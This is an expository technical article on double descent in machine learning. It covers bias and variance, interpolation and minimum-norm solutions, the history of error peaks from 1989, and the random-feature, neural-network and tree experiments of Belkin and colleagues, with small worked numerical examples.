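# Double descent, catastrophic overfitting and catastrophic forgetting in overparameterised models

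## Fitting, overfitting and interpolation: the terms needed

As a machine-learning model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in work of 2018 and 2019. Catastrophic overfitting is the worst of three grades of harm (benign, tempered and catastrophic) that fitting noisy data exactly can do. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. Starting in 2022, Evron and colleagues developed a theory of it for linear models. All of this work concerns overparameterised models, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data exactly. Most of the vocabulary comes from the much older subject of drawing curves through points.

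### A curve through ten points

A model, for these purposes, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its parameters, and training means setting them so that the formula's outputs come close to the right answers, or labels, on a set of examples. Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, use a stock case. They draw ten points from

$$y = \sin(2\pi x) + \epsilon,$$

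where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label and $\epsilon$ is a random error that averages zero. Someone analysing real data would not know about the sine wave, so they fit a polynomial, $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \dots + \theta_K x^K$. A polynomial of degree $K$ has $K+1$ parameters. Least squares, the usual training method here, picks the parameters that make the average squared gap between curve and labels as small as possible.

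Training error is the model's average error on the examples used to fit it, here the ten points. Test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. A straight line ($K=1$) misses the bends of the sine wave, so both errors are high, which is called underfitting. A cubic follows the wave without fitting most of the noise. At degree 9 the curve passes through all ten points, so training error is zero, but it swings far from the sine wave between them and test error rises sharply. This combination of low training error and high test error is called overfitting. The degree-9 fit also has much larger coefficients, ranging from −221.32 to 285.53, while the largest in Wang and Ji's cubic is 1.95.

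None of this shows up in the training error. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that raising a polynomial's degree can never increase training error, because every cubic is also a degree-9 polynomial with six coefficients set to zero.

The $\epsilon$ in the example is label noise, random error in the training labels. In classification, where labels are categories, this means that some examples have the wrong label. Label noise occurs naturally, but experimenters also add it on purpose so that they know how much there is. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) reproduces results from networks trained with 15% artificial label noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

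### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose the ten-point exercise were repeated many times, with ten new points each time, and the fitted curves were overlaid. The straight lines would look much alike and be wrong in the same places, while the degree-9 polynomials would differ wildly from one another. For each type of model, bias is the gap between the average fitted curve and the true curve, and variance is the scatter of the individual curves around that average.

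For squared error the two add up exactly. Write $f(x)$ for the true function, $\hat f_D(x)$ for the model that results from training set $D$, $\bar f(x)$ for the average of $\hat f_D(x)$ over all possible training sets of that size, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. Then the expected error on a new label at $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x))^2\big] \;=\; \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

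To derive this, we can write $y-\hat f_D$ as $\epsilon + (f-\bar f) + (\bar f-\hat f_D)$ and square it. The cross terms average to zero because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training set, and because $\hat f_D$ has mean $\bar f$ over training sets. No model can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$, and the rest of the error comes from bias and variance.

The textbook picture of test error rests on an assumption about how these two terms change as a model gets more flexible. Bias falls, steeply at first and then slowly because less of it is left to remove, while variance rises. In least-squares regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ examples ($p \le n$), the variance averaged over the training inputs is $\sigma^2 p/n$, so each extra parameter adds the same amount of variance. Adding the flattening bias curve to the rising variance line gives a U-shaped curve,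 with the best model at the bottom.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, measured bias and variance for small neural networks. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, with a parameter, or weight, on each connection. Size here means the number of units in the network's inner, or "hidden", layer. The networks had to classify points as above or below a sine curve. They trained each size of network on 100 independent training sets of 100 points and compared the results. When a point's position fully determined its class, the largest network tested, with 15 hidden units, did best. When they randomly shifted each point before assigning its class, which amounts to label noise near the boundary, a network with one hidden unit did best. So the bottom of the U moves towards smaller models as label noise increases.

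In their second experiment, Geman and colleagues used handwritten digits with a fifth of the pixels flipped. As expected, bias fell and variance rose with the number of hidden units, except that variance dipped slightly in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and to stopping training early. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

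The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any model. The U-shaped test-error curve also needs variance to keep rising as the model grows, and nothing in the formula requires that. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the theory, describes the U as part of the dominant paradigm in supervised learning and quotes a popular reference work on the consequence, that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". The practical advice was to enlarge the model only until test error stopped falling.

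### Exact fits, and the choice among them

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including its noise, so that training error is zero. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model first becomes able to do this. For a polynomial fitted to ten points with distinct inputs, the threshold is degree 9, where the polynomial has ten parameters, one for each point.

Cosma Shalizi (2024), in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*, calculates one part of the error caused by an exact fit. If we keep the same ten inputs and draw new labels for them, an interpolating model still predicts the old label, which is the truth plus the old noise, while the new label is the truth plus new noise. The expected squared error is therefore $2\sigma^2$, twice the error of the true function. This holds for every interpolating model, but Shalizi notes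 that some do decidedly better than others at inputs outside the training set.

At the threshold, exactly one degree-9 polynomial passes through the ten given points, so it must fit their noise, whatever coefficients that requires. At degree 10, there are infinitely many exact fits. Adding any constant multiple of $(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_{10})$ to the degree-9 polynomial gives another exact fit, because this product is zero at all ten training inputs. All these fits have zero training error, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

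When a polynomial's degree is high enough that many different curves fit the data exactly, the training method determines which one is chosen. Geman and colleagues remarked in 1992 that the solution may then depend critically on the algorithm and its starting point. Belkin adds that in overparameterised linear models most of the exact fits generalise poorly. Yet extra parameters do not necessarily make predictions worse. In the simulations of *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024), a degree-10 polynomial fitted to ten random points predicted about as accurately as a cubic, at least close to those points, where prediction is easier than it is far away.

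The smallest possible case shows how a training method makes the choice. Take a linear model with two parameters and a single training example, whose inputs are both 1 and whose label is 2. Call the parameters $x_1$ and $x_2$ (the letters now stand for the unknowns, not the inputs). An exact fit means

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2.$$

The settings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −1) all satisfy this, as does every other point on the straight line through them. The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. Every exact fit has the form $(1+s,\,1-s)$ for some number $s$, and its sum of squares is $2+2s^2$, which is smallest at $s=0$. So the minimum-norm solution is (1, 1), whose sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 10 for (3, −1).

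Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) without any instruction to keep the parameters small. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers training error fastest. If the quantity to lower is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2-2)^2$, the slope is $x_1+x_2-2$ in both the $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions, so each step changes both parameters by the same amount. With a step size of one quarter, the path from (0, 0) runs through (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.875, 0.875) towards (1, 1). Other starting points can lead to other exact fits. A run that begins at (2, −1) keeps the difference of 3 between its two parameters and ends at (2.5, −0.5).

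The same argument covers linear regression of any size. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$, the labels in a vector $y$ and the parameters in a vector $w$. The slope of the training error is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. A run that starts at zero therefore never leaves the set of weighted sums of training inputs. Any two exact fits differ by a vector at right angles to every training input, since the difference must leave all the predictions unchanged. Only one exact fit can lie in the set, and by Pythagoras's theorem any other is longer. When the inputs are linearly independent there is a formula for it,

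$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

and in the small case, where $XX^\top = 2$, it gives (1, 1) again. Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step does converge to this point.

The result applies to linear models and is easy to overgeneralise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works a similar example, $x_1+2x_2=1$ with neither parameter negative. Gradient descent from zero gives the minimum-norm solution (1/5, 2/5). If each parameter is instead written as the square of another number, and gradient descent is run on those numbers from a tiny positive start, the answer approaches (0, 1/2), the exact fit whose parameters have the smallest sum. The training example and the set of exact fits are the same in both runs, and only the way the model is written has changed. For deep networks, which are not linear in their parameters, the minimum-norm solution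 is therefore at best a guide to what gradient descent will find.

### Three things to vary

Model size and the number of training examples are two of the three quantities an experimenter can change to move a model across the interpolation threshold. Model size is the degree of a polynomial or the number of units in a network. Adding training examples has the opposite effect to enlarging the model, because it gives the model more conditions to satisfy. Wang and Ji keep the degree at 9 and raise the number of points. With 15 points the worst of the overfitting has gone, and with 100 the fitted curve follows the sine wave closely.

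The third factor is training time, usually counted in epochs, or passes through the training data. A network that could interpolate the data will not do so if training stops too early. In the digit experiments of Geman and colleagues, a network with only four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 steps of gradient descent. After that, its training error kept falling but its test error rose. Bias fell steadily with training time and variance grew, much as they do with network size. A network's interpolation threshold therefore depends on the length and method of training as well as the number of parameters.

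### Overfitting and forgetting

An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones from the same source. Forgetting occurs when a model trains on at least two tasks in sequence and gets worse at an earlier one. It can affect even examples the model once fitted perfectly, and it does not require label noise.

Catastrophic forgetting can occur even in the two-parameter model. Training from zero on the first task, $x_1+x_2=2$, moves the parameters to (1, 1). The second task has a single example with inputs 1 and 0 and label 0, so an exact fit requires $x_1=0$. Gradient descent on this task changes only $x_1$, which moves the parameters to (0, 1). The model now fits the second task exactly, but on the first task's example it outputs 1 instead of 2. The parameters (0, 2) would have fitted both tasks.

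## Error peaks observed before 2018

The first published curves with a peak at the interpolation threshold date from 1989, about thirty years before double descent had a name. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained linear classifiers on artificial data and found that as the number of training examples grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. Loog, Viering and colleagues trace the subject back to this experiment in *A brief prehistory of double descent* (2020).

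The training rule was the pseudo-inverse solution. It labels one class +1 and the other −1, fits a linear function to these labels by least squares, and predicts the class from the sign of the output. When many linear functions fit exactly, it chooses the minimum-norm one.

Physicists studied the same rule using statistical mechanics, the theory of systems with very many interacting parts. They plotted error against $\alpha = n/N$, the number of examples divided by the number of parameters, because a sample is large or small only relative to the model. In 1990, Opper, Kinzel and colleagues proved that, in particular settings and as $N$ grows without limit, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as $\alpha$ moves away from 1. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* points out that plots of the curve appear in the 1990 paper and in a 1993 review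 by Watkin, Rau and Biehl. Opper returned to the subject in overview chapters published in 1995 and 2001.

### Why the peak falls where examples equal dimensions

A model with two parameters can produce the whole curve. Suppose the true rule adds the two inputs, so the true parameters are (1, 1), and each training label is off by 0.1. Example A has inputs (1, 0) and label 1.1 instead of 1. Example B has inputs (1, 0.1) and label 1.0 instead of 1.1. Example C has inputs (0, 1) and label 1.1 instead of 1. Suppose also that the two test inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the test labels have no noise. The average squared test error is then the squared distance between the chosen parameters and (1, 1).

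| Training examples | Exact fits | Parameters chosen | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | every setting | (0, 0) | 2 |
| A | a line of settings | (1.1, 0) | 1.01 |
| A and B | one | (1.1, −1) | 4.01 |
| A, B and C | none | (1.00, 1.09) | 0.008 |

With A alone, the minimum-norm solution leaves the second parameter at zero, an error of 1. Adding B leaves only one exact fit. The inputs of A and B differ only in the second coordinate, by 0.1, while their labels differ by −0.1, so the second parameter has to be −0.1/0.1 = −1. The noise changed the gap between the labels by 0.2, and dividing by 0.1 turned this into an error of 2. With C added, no exact fit exists, so least squares compromises between the three labels. Because C has a large second input, it constrains the second parameter far better than the small gap between A and B could.

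Random inputs in many dimensions can cause a problem similar to that of the near-parallel inputs of A and B. In a model with 100 parameters and inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, each example's squared length averages 100. With $n$ examples, part of each one is a weighted sum of the other $n-1$, and only the remainder points in a new direction. For $n \le 100$, the squared length of that remainder averages $101-n$, which is 51 with 50 examples and 1 with 100. An exact fit has to use this remainder to match the example's label, so an error of $\epsilon$ in the label moves the parameters by $\epsilon$ divided by the remainder's length. Near $n=100$ the remainders are short, so the noise in every label moves the parameters much further.

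Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, already connected the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. Those eigenvalues measure how much the inputs vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For A and B, the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are about 2.005 and 0.005, and the damage occurs in the direction with the smaller one. The peak can occur even without mistaken labels, because correct labels of +1 and −1 generally differ from any linear function of the inputs, and an exact fit amplifies those differences in the same way.

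### Peaking in small-sample classifiers

Pattern recognition researchers encountered the problem in practice because they often had more measurements per object than objects. They called it peaking. Their model was the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, which is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on class labels. Raudys and Duin analysed its expected error in 1998. In *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (2000), Duin varied the number of features while keeping the training set fixed. According to Loog and colleagues, he was the first to show curves on real data quite similar to the double descent curves of 2019.

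Skurichina and Duin found in 1998 that adding random features to a discriminant at its error peak can improve it, even though the features carry no information about the class. The two-parameter example shows how this can work. If A and B have a third input, 1 for A and −1 for B, the two examples become perpendicular, and fitting them no longer requires dividing by a small gap. The minimum-norm solution becomes roughly (1.05, 0.05, 0.05), and test error drops from 4.01 to 0.91. A third input equal to 1 for both would have left the gap unchanged, but many random features are unlikely to all match in this way.

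Early work also examined ways to reduce the peak. Vallet's group showed in 1989 that some form of regularisation, meaning a restraint on the fit such as a penalty on large parameters, helps. Krijthe and Loog reported in 2016 that unlabelled data can regularise the discriminant but can also make the peak worse. Some methods had no peak. In Duin and Skurichina's experiments, the error of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, changed monotonically. The physicists' calculations gave the same result for a closely related rule, the perceptron of optimal stability. This is probably because these methods only require each example to lie far enough on the correct side of the boundary. They do not have to fit +1 or −1 exactly, so their error need not peak when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions.

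Practitioners around 2000 probably saw the peak as a defect of one method that they knew how to avoid. Few people had a reason to prefer working in the region beyond it.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels, although there was no rule to learn. Yet the same kind of network, trained on the true labels, classified new images well. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but classified new images steadily less well as the share of randomised labels grew.

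The experiment did not chart error against model size, so it was not a sighting of the peak. Its target was a family of theoretical guarantees. One of them uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models $\mathcal H$ can match labels $\sigma_i$ set to +1 or −1 by coin toss:

$$\mathcal R(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big].$$

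Under the guarantee, test error is at most the training error plus a penalty that grows with $\mathcal R(\mathcal H)$. If the models output +1 or −1 and can fit every set of coin-toss labels, $\mathcal R(\mathcal H)$ reaches its maximum of 1. The bound on the error rate is then at least 100%, a limit that every classifier meets. The networks' good results on real images therefore needed another explanation, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such large models are simple.

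Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that conclusion. He reproduces the mixed-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method that is not a neural network. It too fits every altered label on CIFAR-10 and gets gradually worse on new images. Wilson also points to an older kind of guarantee. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

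$$\text{test error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

when the error on each example lies between 0 and 1. The size of the class does not appear. If the weights favour models with short descriptions, a network that has found a compact rule gets a useful guarantee, while one that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels does not. This is a good answer to the claim that no existing measure could tell the two apart. It leaves open why training tends to find the compact solution, and Wilson himself calls the stronger preference of larger models for compressible solutions an open question.

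### Falling variance and jammed particles

Once large networks that interpolate their training data had become common, several groups studied how error changes as models grow to that size. Advani and Saxe (2017) solved the gradient descent training of linear models with at least as many parameters as examples. They found that overtraining is worst when the number of free parameters equals the number of examples, so both smaller and larger models do better. Large models are partly protected by what they called a frozen subspace, the directions at right angles to every training input, along which gradient descent never moves the parameters. Because random starting values in this subspace survive training, they recommended starting with small weights.

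Neal and colleagues (2018) revisited the measurement Geman and colleagues made in 1992, using modern, much wider networks. They separated the variance due to the choice of training set from the variance due to randomness in training, such as the starting weights, and found that bias and variance can both fall as width grows. This was direct evidence against applying the textbook U-shaped error curve to network width, but it did not show a peak, since test error also falls if bias and variance only fall. A peak requires variance to rise steeply first, and an experiment that starts with fairly wide networks can miss that rise.

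Spigler and colleagues (2018) did find the rise. They compared the interpolation threshold to jamming, in which loose particles pack together until they lock. Small frictionless rubber balls in a box can be arranged in many ways without overlapping. If they all slowly swell, they have less room to move, until at one density they touch at so many points that they can no longer move out of each other's way. The number of contacts is then about equal to the number of coordinates needed to describe the balls' positions, three per ball. If the balls swell further, some must press into others, and the squeezed rubber stores energy.

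A network's weights correspond to the balls' coordinates, and each training example is a constraint, like the rule that two balls must not overlap. Spigler and colleagues trained with a hinge loss, which is zero when an example lies on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin and grows with any shortfall. Similarly, the elastic energy between two balls is zero until they touch and grows as they overlap more. An overparameterised network corresponds to loose balls because it can satisfy every constraint. Adding examples or removing weights brings it to the jamming point, beyond which some training error is unavoidable. As they enlarged their networks from the jammed side, test error first fell, then rose to a sharp cusp at the transition and then fell slowly.

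The comparison with a box of balls explains well where training error can first reach zero and why the change is abrupt. It explains less about test error, because nothing in the box corresponds to a new example. Noise amplification in the linear model explains test error better.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review by Huang and Deng (2026), combines the two accounts and describes the threshold as a phase transition like those in constraint-satisfaction problems. In models smaller than the threshold size, no setting of the parameters satisfies every constraint. At the threshold, the constraints become "marginally satisfiable" and the solution is highly sensitive to noise. In larger models, the exact fits typically form a high-dimensional set. The table of examples A, B and C shows the same sequence in reverse, from a line of exact fits to a single point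 to none. In solvable models such as linear regression, Huang and Deng locate the peak where the covariance matrix of the data becomes singular and the variance of the solution diverges. For deep nonlinear networks, they call the analogy useful but say a complete theory is still missing.

### Why the curve drew little notice

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, list Advani and Saxe, Neal and Spigler, together with a 1997 paper by Bös and Opper, among those who had already observed the transition in neural networks. Even so, they suggest that double descent "may have been historically overlooked", and they give reasons for its absence from each field:

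- Classical statistics mostly studied linear models with a small, fixed set of features, so nobody enlarged the model past the threshold.
- Nonparametric statistics did use very flexible models, but almost always with smoothing or regularisation, which can flatten the peak or prevent interpolation altogether.
- Random Fourier features, a method that lets an experimenter choose any number of features, began as a cheap substitute for a more expensive technique. The saving exists only when there are far fewer features than examples, so users had no reason to go near the threshold.
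- Small neural networks are sensitive to their starting weights, which makes their error curves erratic. The peak is also narrow enough to fall between the sizes someone happens to test, and practitioners usually stop training when test error stops improving, which hides it.

These reasons fit mainstream statistics and neural-network practice well, but they do not fit Duin, who took an unregularised linear model past the threshold on real data and published the result. Loog and colleagues object on this point, writing that the twofold descent "has not been overlooked historically". But they grant that the 2019 findings go "significantly" beyond minimum-norm linear regression, since those findings include two-layer neural networks and random forests. *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020) appeared in the same journal under the heading "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon".

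Wilson objects more broadly that people present double descent as a mystery of deep learning, although it also occurs in simple linear models and physicists described it decades ago. He calls it "hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon" and dates its introduction to at least 1989, citing a paper by Opper and colleagues from that year rather than Vallet's. He says he is not trying to settle who first explained what. Huang and Deng credit a third 1989 paper, by Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson, with identifying the essential structure.

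The critics are right that the peak itself was not new. There is a stronger case that the 2019 work was novel in the range of models tested and in the claim that error beyond the peak typically falls below the best value before it. This distinction was easily lost, and by December 2019 a forum post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, credited Belkin and colleagues with discovering the phenomenon first.

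## The double-descent curve of Belkin and colleagues, 2018–2019

Belkin and colleagues based their claim that test error descends a second time, to a lower level, on experiments with three kinds of model: regression on random features, neural networks with one hidden layer, and ensembles of decision trees. They circulated the work in 2018, and *PNAS* published it in July 2019. In every experiment they minimised squared error on the training set and plotted training and test error against a measure of model size.

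The main results come from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. To use squared error for classification, Belkin and colleagues turned each label into ten numbers, a 1 for the correct digit and a 0 for each of the others. A model then needs ten outputs, one per digit.

### Random Fourier features

The random-feature experiment is linear regression on inputs that the experimenter makes up. Each output has the form

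$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,e^{\,i\langle v_k,\,x\rangle},$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $v_k$ is a list of 784 random numbers, and $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is the sum of their products, pixel by pixel. The complex exponential combines the cosine and sine of that sum, so each term is a wave that runs in a random direction through the space of possible pictures. The experimenter draws the $v_k$ once and never changes them. Training sets only the coefficients $a_k$, so the model is linear in its parameters however complicated its response to a picture.

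Belkin and colleagues trained on 10,000 images of digits. Each output has its own $N$ coefficients and is fitted to 10,000 target values, so the interpolation threshold is $N=10{,}000$. They used the pseudo-inverse solution throughout, which is ordinary least squares below the threshold and the minimum-norm solution above it.

Test error fell, then rose to a peak at $N=10{,}000$, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past that point, its accuracy improved dramatically and exceeded that of the best model before the peak. The norm of the coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares) also rose up to the threshold and fell after it.

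They ran this experiment only once per dataset because, they said, the results were highly consistent. The peak appeared at the same $N$ on 10,000-example subsets of four other datasets, covering photographs, house numbers, speech and text. It also appeared when they replaced the waves with ReLU features, which are zero on one side of a random boundary and rise in a straight line on the other. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reproduced the digit curve using only the cosine part of each wave. Users of the method normally chose far fewer features than the number at the peak. In some statistical analyses, the recommended number was proportional to $\sqrt n\log n$, which for 10,000 examples is about 900 if the constant is one.

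The right-hand end of the curve has a definite limit. By the formula for the minimum-norm solution, predictions depend on the features only through products between pairs of examples. For two pictures $x$ and $z$, the average of those products over the $N$ waves approaches

$$K(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

as $N$ grows, where $1/\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random numbers in $v_k$. This function, the Gaussian kernel, measures how similar two pictures are. In the limit the model becomes a kernel machine, which predicts with a weighted sum of a new picture's similarities to the training pictures and chooses the weights to fit every label exactly. It is the minimum-norm solution among infinitely many features. In the experiment it was more accurate than the random-feature model at every finite $N$, and the falling coefficient norm levelled off at the kernel machine's norm.

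### A network with one hidden layer

In the second experiment, training adjusted the first layer of weights as well as the last. Belkin and colleagues used 4,000 digits and varied the number of hidden units, $H$. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and a constant, and each of the ten outputs has $H$ incoming weights and a constant, so the number of parameters is

$$785H+10(H+1)=795H+10.$$

An exact fit requires all ten outputs to be right on all 4,000 examples, which gives 40,000 equations. Setting the number of parameters, $795H+10$, equal to 40,000 gives $H\approx 50.3$. The threshold did appear at about 50 hidden units, and test error peaked there. In general, the threshold for squared error lies where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of classes. The same rule holds for the random-feature model, but each class there has its own $N$ coefficients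 and 10,000 equations, so the number of classes cancels and the threshold is at $N=10{,}000$.

A network with 50 hidden units can interpolate the training data only because training also changes its features. If its first layer were frozen, it would have only 51 adjustable parameters per output to satisfy 4,000 equations.

*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) explains the rule through the Hessian, the matrix that records how sharply training error curves in each direction of parameter space. The number of parameters limits how many directions have any curvature in a small model, and the number of equations limits it in a large one. When the two limits are equal, the smallest nonzero curvature shrinks towards zero. The near-parallel examples A and B had the same problem, with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.005. Only parameters and equations that add something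 new count towards the rule. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every training picture does not help the fit, and such redundancy can move the threshold a long way.

The rule also depends on squared error. Logistic loss, a common alternative for classification, sets no exact target value. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (2020) places the threshold for that loss at the size where the model can first separate the two classes, a size that depends on the data.

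Belkin and colleagues applied their rule to ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in about a thousand classes. Interpolating it might take a billion parameters, more than many of the networks then used on it had. They concluded that such networks lay to the left of the peak, where the U-shaped curve was the better guide. This substantially limits the paper's message, since it leaves some of the best-known successes of deep learning at the time outside the second descent. The billion is only a rough figure, though, and a network trained with a loss that does not require exact outputs could need far fewer parameters.

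How Belkin and colleagues trained the networks affects how much can be concluded from the peak. Because small networks are sensitive to their starting weights, training error does not fall reliably as the network grows. To prevent this, they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one and gave only the added units random weights. Above the threshold, they started every network from random weights. They also shrank the step size when training networks below the threshold, and stopped once the network classified every training example correctly or after 6,000 epochs. Above it, they kept the step size fixed and always trained for 6,000 epochs.

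The appendix includes a run on MNIST with random starting weights at every network size. The results varied much more than with reused weights, but Belkin and colleagues called the double descent "still clearly discernible". Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, thought the small remaining peak could be noise. By his reading of the plots, reusing weights lowered test accuracy at the threshold from about 85% to 80% and raised squared error from about 0.35 to 0.55. Much of the network peak's height therefore comes from reusing weights. Shah had dismissed double descent based on this paper, and changed his mind only when experiments on larger networks appeared later that year.

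### Forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and gives every example in a leaf the same prediction. More leaves allow a closer fit, and a tree with as many leaves as training examples can always interpolate if no two inputs are identical. Such a tree cannot be split further, so Belkin and colleagues enlarged the model by averaging several fully grown trees, which differed because each split considered a random selection of features. The horizontal axis therefore shows the number of leaves in a single tree up to the threshold and the number of trees in a forest beyond it.

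On 10,000 digits, test error followed the double-descent curve. The second descent occurred because averaging the trees evens out their predictions between training examples, where each tree jumps from one answer to another in different places. The forest still interpolates, since if every tree gives the exact label on a training example, so does their average.

Boosting gave a similar curve. It adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Belkin and colleagues limited each tree to ten leaves and added trees until the model interpolated, then averaged several such models. To interpolate quickly, they had to let each new tree correct 85% of the remaining error. When each tree corrected only 10%, which acts as regularisation, the double descent was less apparent.

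Both tree experiments switch from enlarging one model to averaging many exactly where the second descent begins, and Curth and colleagues argue that this switch produces the double-descent shape. The results are convincing evidence that averaging helps interpolating models, but much weaker evidence that the number of parameters matters in itself.

### The small-norm explanation

Belkin and colleagues proposed that error falls beyond the threshold because larger classes of models contain smoother functions that fit the training data exactly, and the training method finds them. They measured smoothness by a norm, which is small for functions that vary gradually, and described the preference for small norms as a form of Occam's razor.

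Belkin later put the argument in one line. If a larger class of functions includes everything in a smaller one, the set $S_2$ of exact fits in the larger class includes the set $S_1$ of exact fits in the smaller. Therefore

$$\min_{f\in S_2}\|f\|\;\le\;\min_{f\in S_1}\|f\|.$$

If the same norm measures smoothness in both classes, the larger class contains the smoothest exact fit from the smaller one and may contain a smoother one. The smoother fit predicts better only if the true function is also smooth by that norm.

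Belkin and colleagues illustrated the effect in one dimension by fitting ten points with random ReLU features, first 40 and then 4,000. Both curves pass through all ten points. The 40-feature curve swings widely between them, while the 4,000-feature curve looks smooth, although both are piecewise linear. The norm of the coefficients, multiplied by the square root of the number of features, falls from about 695 to about 159.

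The multiplication matters because coefficients can shrink without changing the function. The equation $x_1+x_2=2$ has the minimum-norm solution (1, 1), with norm $\sqrt2$. If we duplicate both inputs, the minimum-norm solution has four parameters of ½ and norm 1, but every prediction stays the same. Multiplying the norm by the square root of the number of parameters gives 2 in both cases. The figures 695 and 159 already include this correction, so the drop reflects a real difference between the two curves.

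For noiseless data, Belkin and colleagues proved a theorem in support of the preference. Suppose that the true function $h^*$ belongs to the class of functions available to the kernel machine, that the $n$ training inputs fall at random over a $d$-dimensional cube, and that the labels contain no error. Then, with high probability, every function $h$ in the class that fits the data exactly satisfies

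$$\sup_x|h(x)-h^*(x)|\;<\;A\,e^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\big(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\big)$$

for some positive constants $A$ and $B$. The proof looks at the difference $h-h^*$, which is zero at every training input and has a norm of at most $\|h^*\|+\|h\|$. As the inputs fill the cube, a function with a limited norm has no room to move far from zero between them. The true function is itself an exact fit, so the minimum-norm solution has a norm no larger than $\|h^*\|$ and gets the best bound of all.

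The theorem justifies choosing a small norm, but it does not establish the double-descent curve. It covers only the infinite class, so it does not show how error changes with $N$, and it does not allow for label noise. It is also very weak in high dimensions. For 10,000 examples with 784 pixels each, $(n/\log n)^{1/d}$ is about 1.009, and a million examples would raise it only to 1.014.

For finite $N$, the appendix simulates a model that uses waves on a circle instead of pictures. With 256 training examples, averaged over 20 trials, both test error and the norm peaked at 256 waves, and the error with the largest number of waves was lower than with any number below 256. This happened with both slightly noisy and noise-free labels. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, have since solved a closely related model exactly, and their solution shows when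 the second descent reaches a lower error than the first. With $D$ possible waves, true coefficients whose squares add up to 1, and $D/4$ examples, predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1 in the coefficients, and no model below the threshold improves on that. Using all $D$ waves gives an error of 0.75 if the labels are exact, but 1.25 if the noise has twice the energy of the signal. Belkin and colleagues were therefore right to include "typically" in their claim, because the smaller model has the lower error when there is enough noise.

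Mathematicians have also derived the random-feature curve. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the number of features $N$ fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows. Test error is close to the kernel machine's when $n$ is far below $N$, peaks at $n=N$, and then settles at the error that comes from having only $N$ features. *The φ Curve* (2025) shows that, for linear and random-feature models, the double descent disappears when test error is plotted against the norm. Overparameterised models still do better on that plot than underparameterised ones, so the norm does not explain the whole difference.

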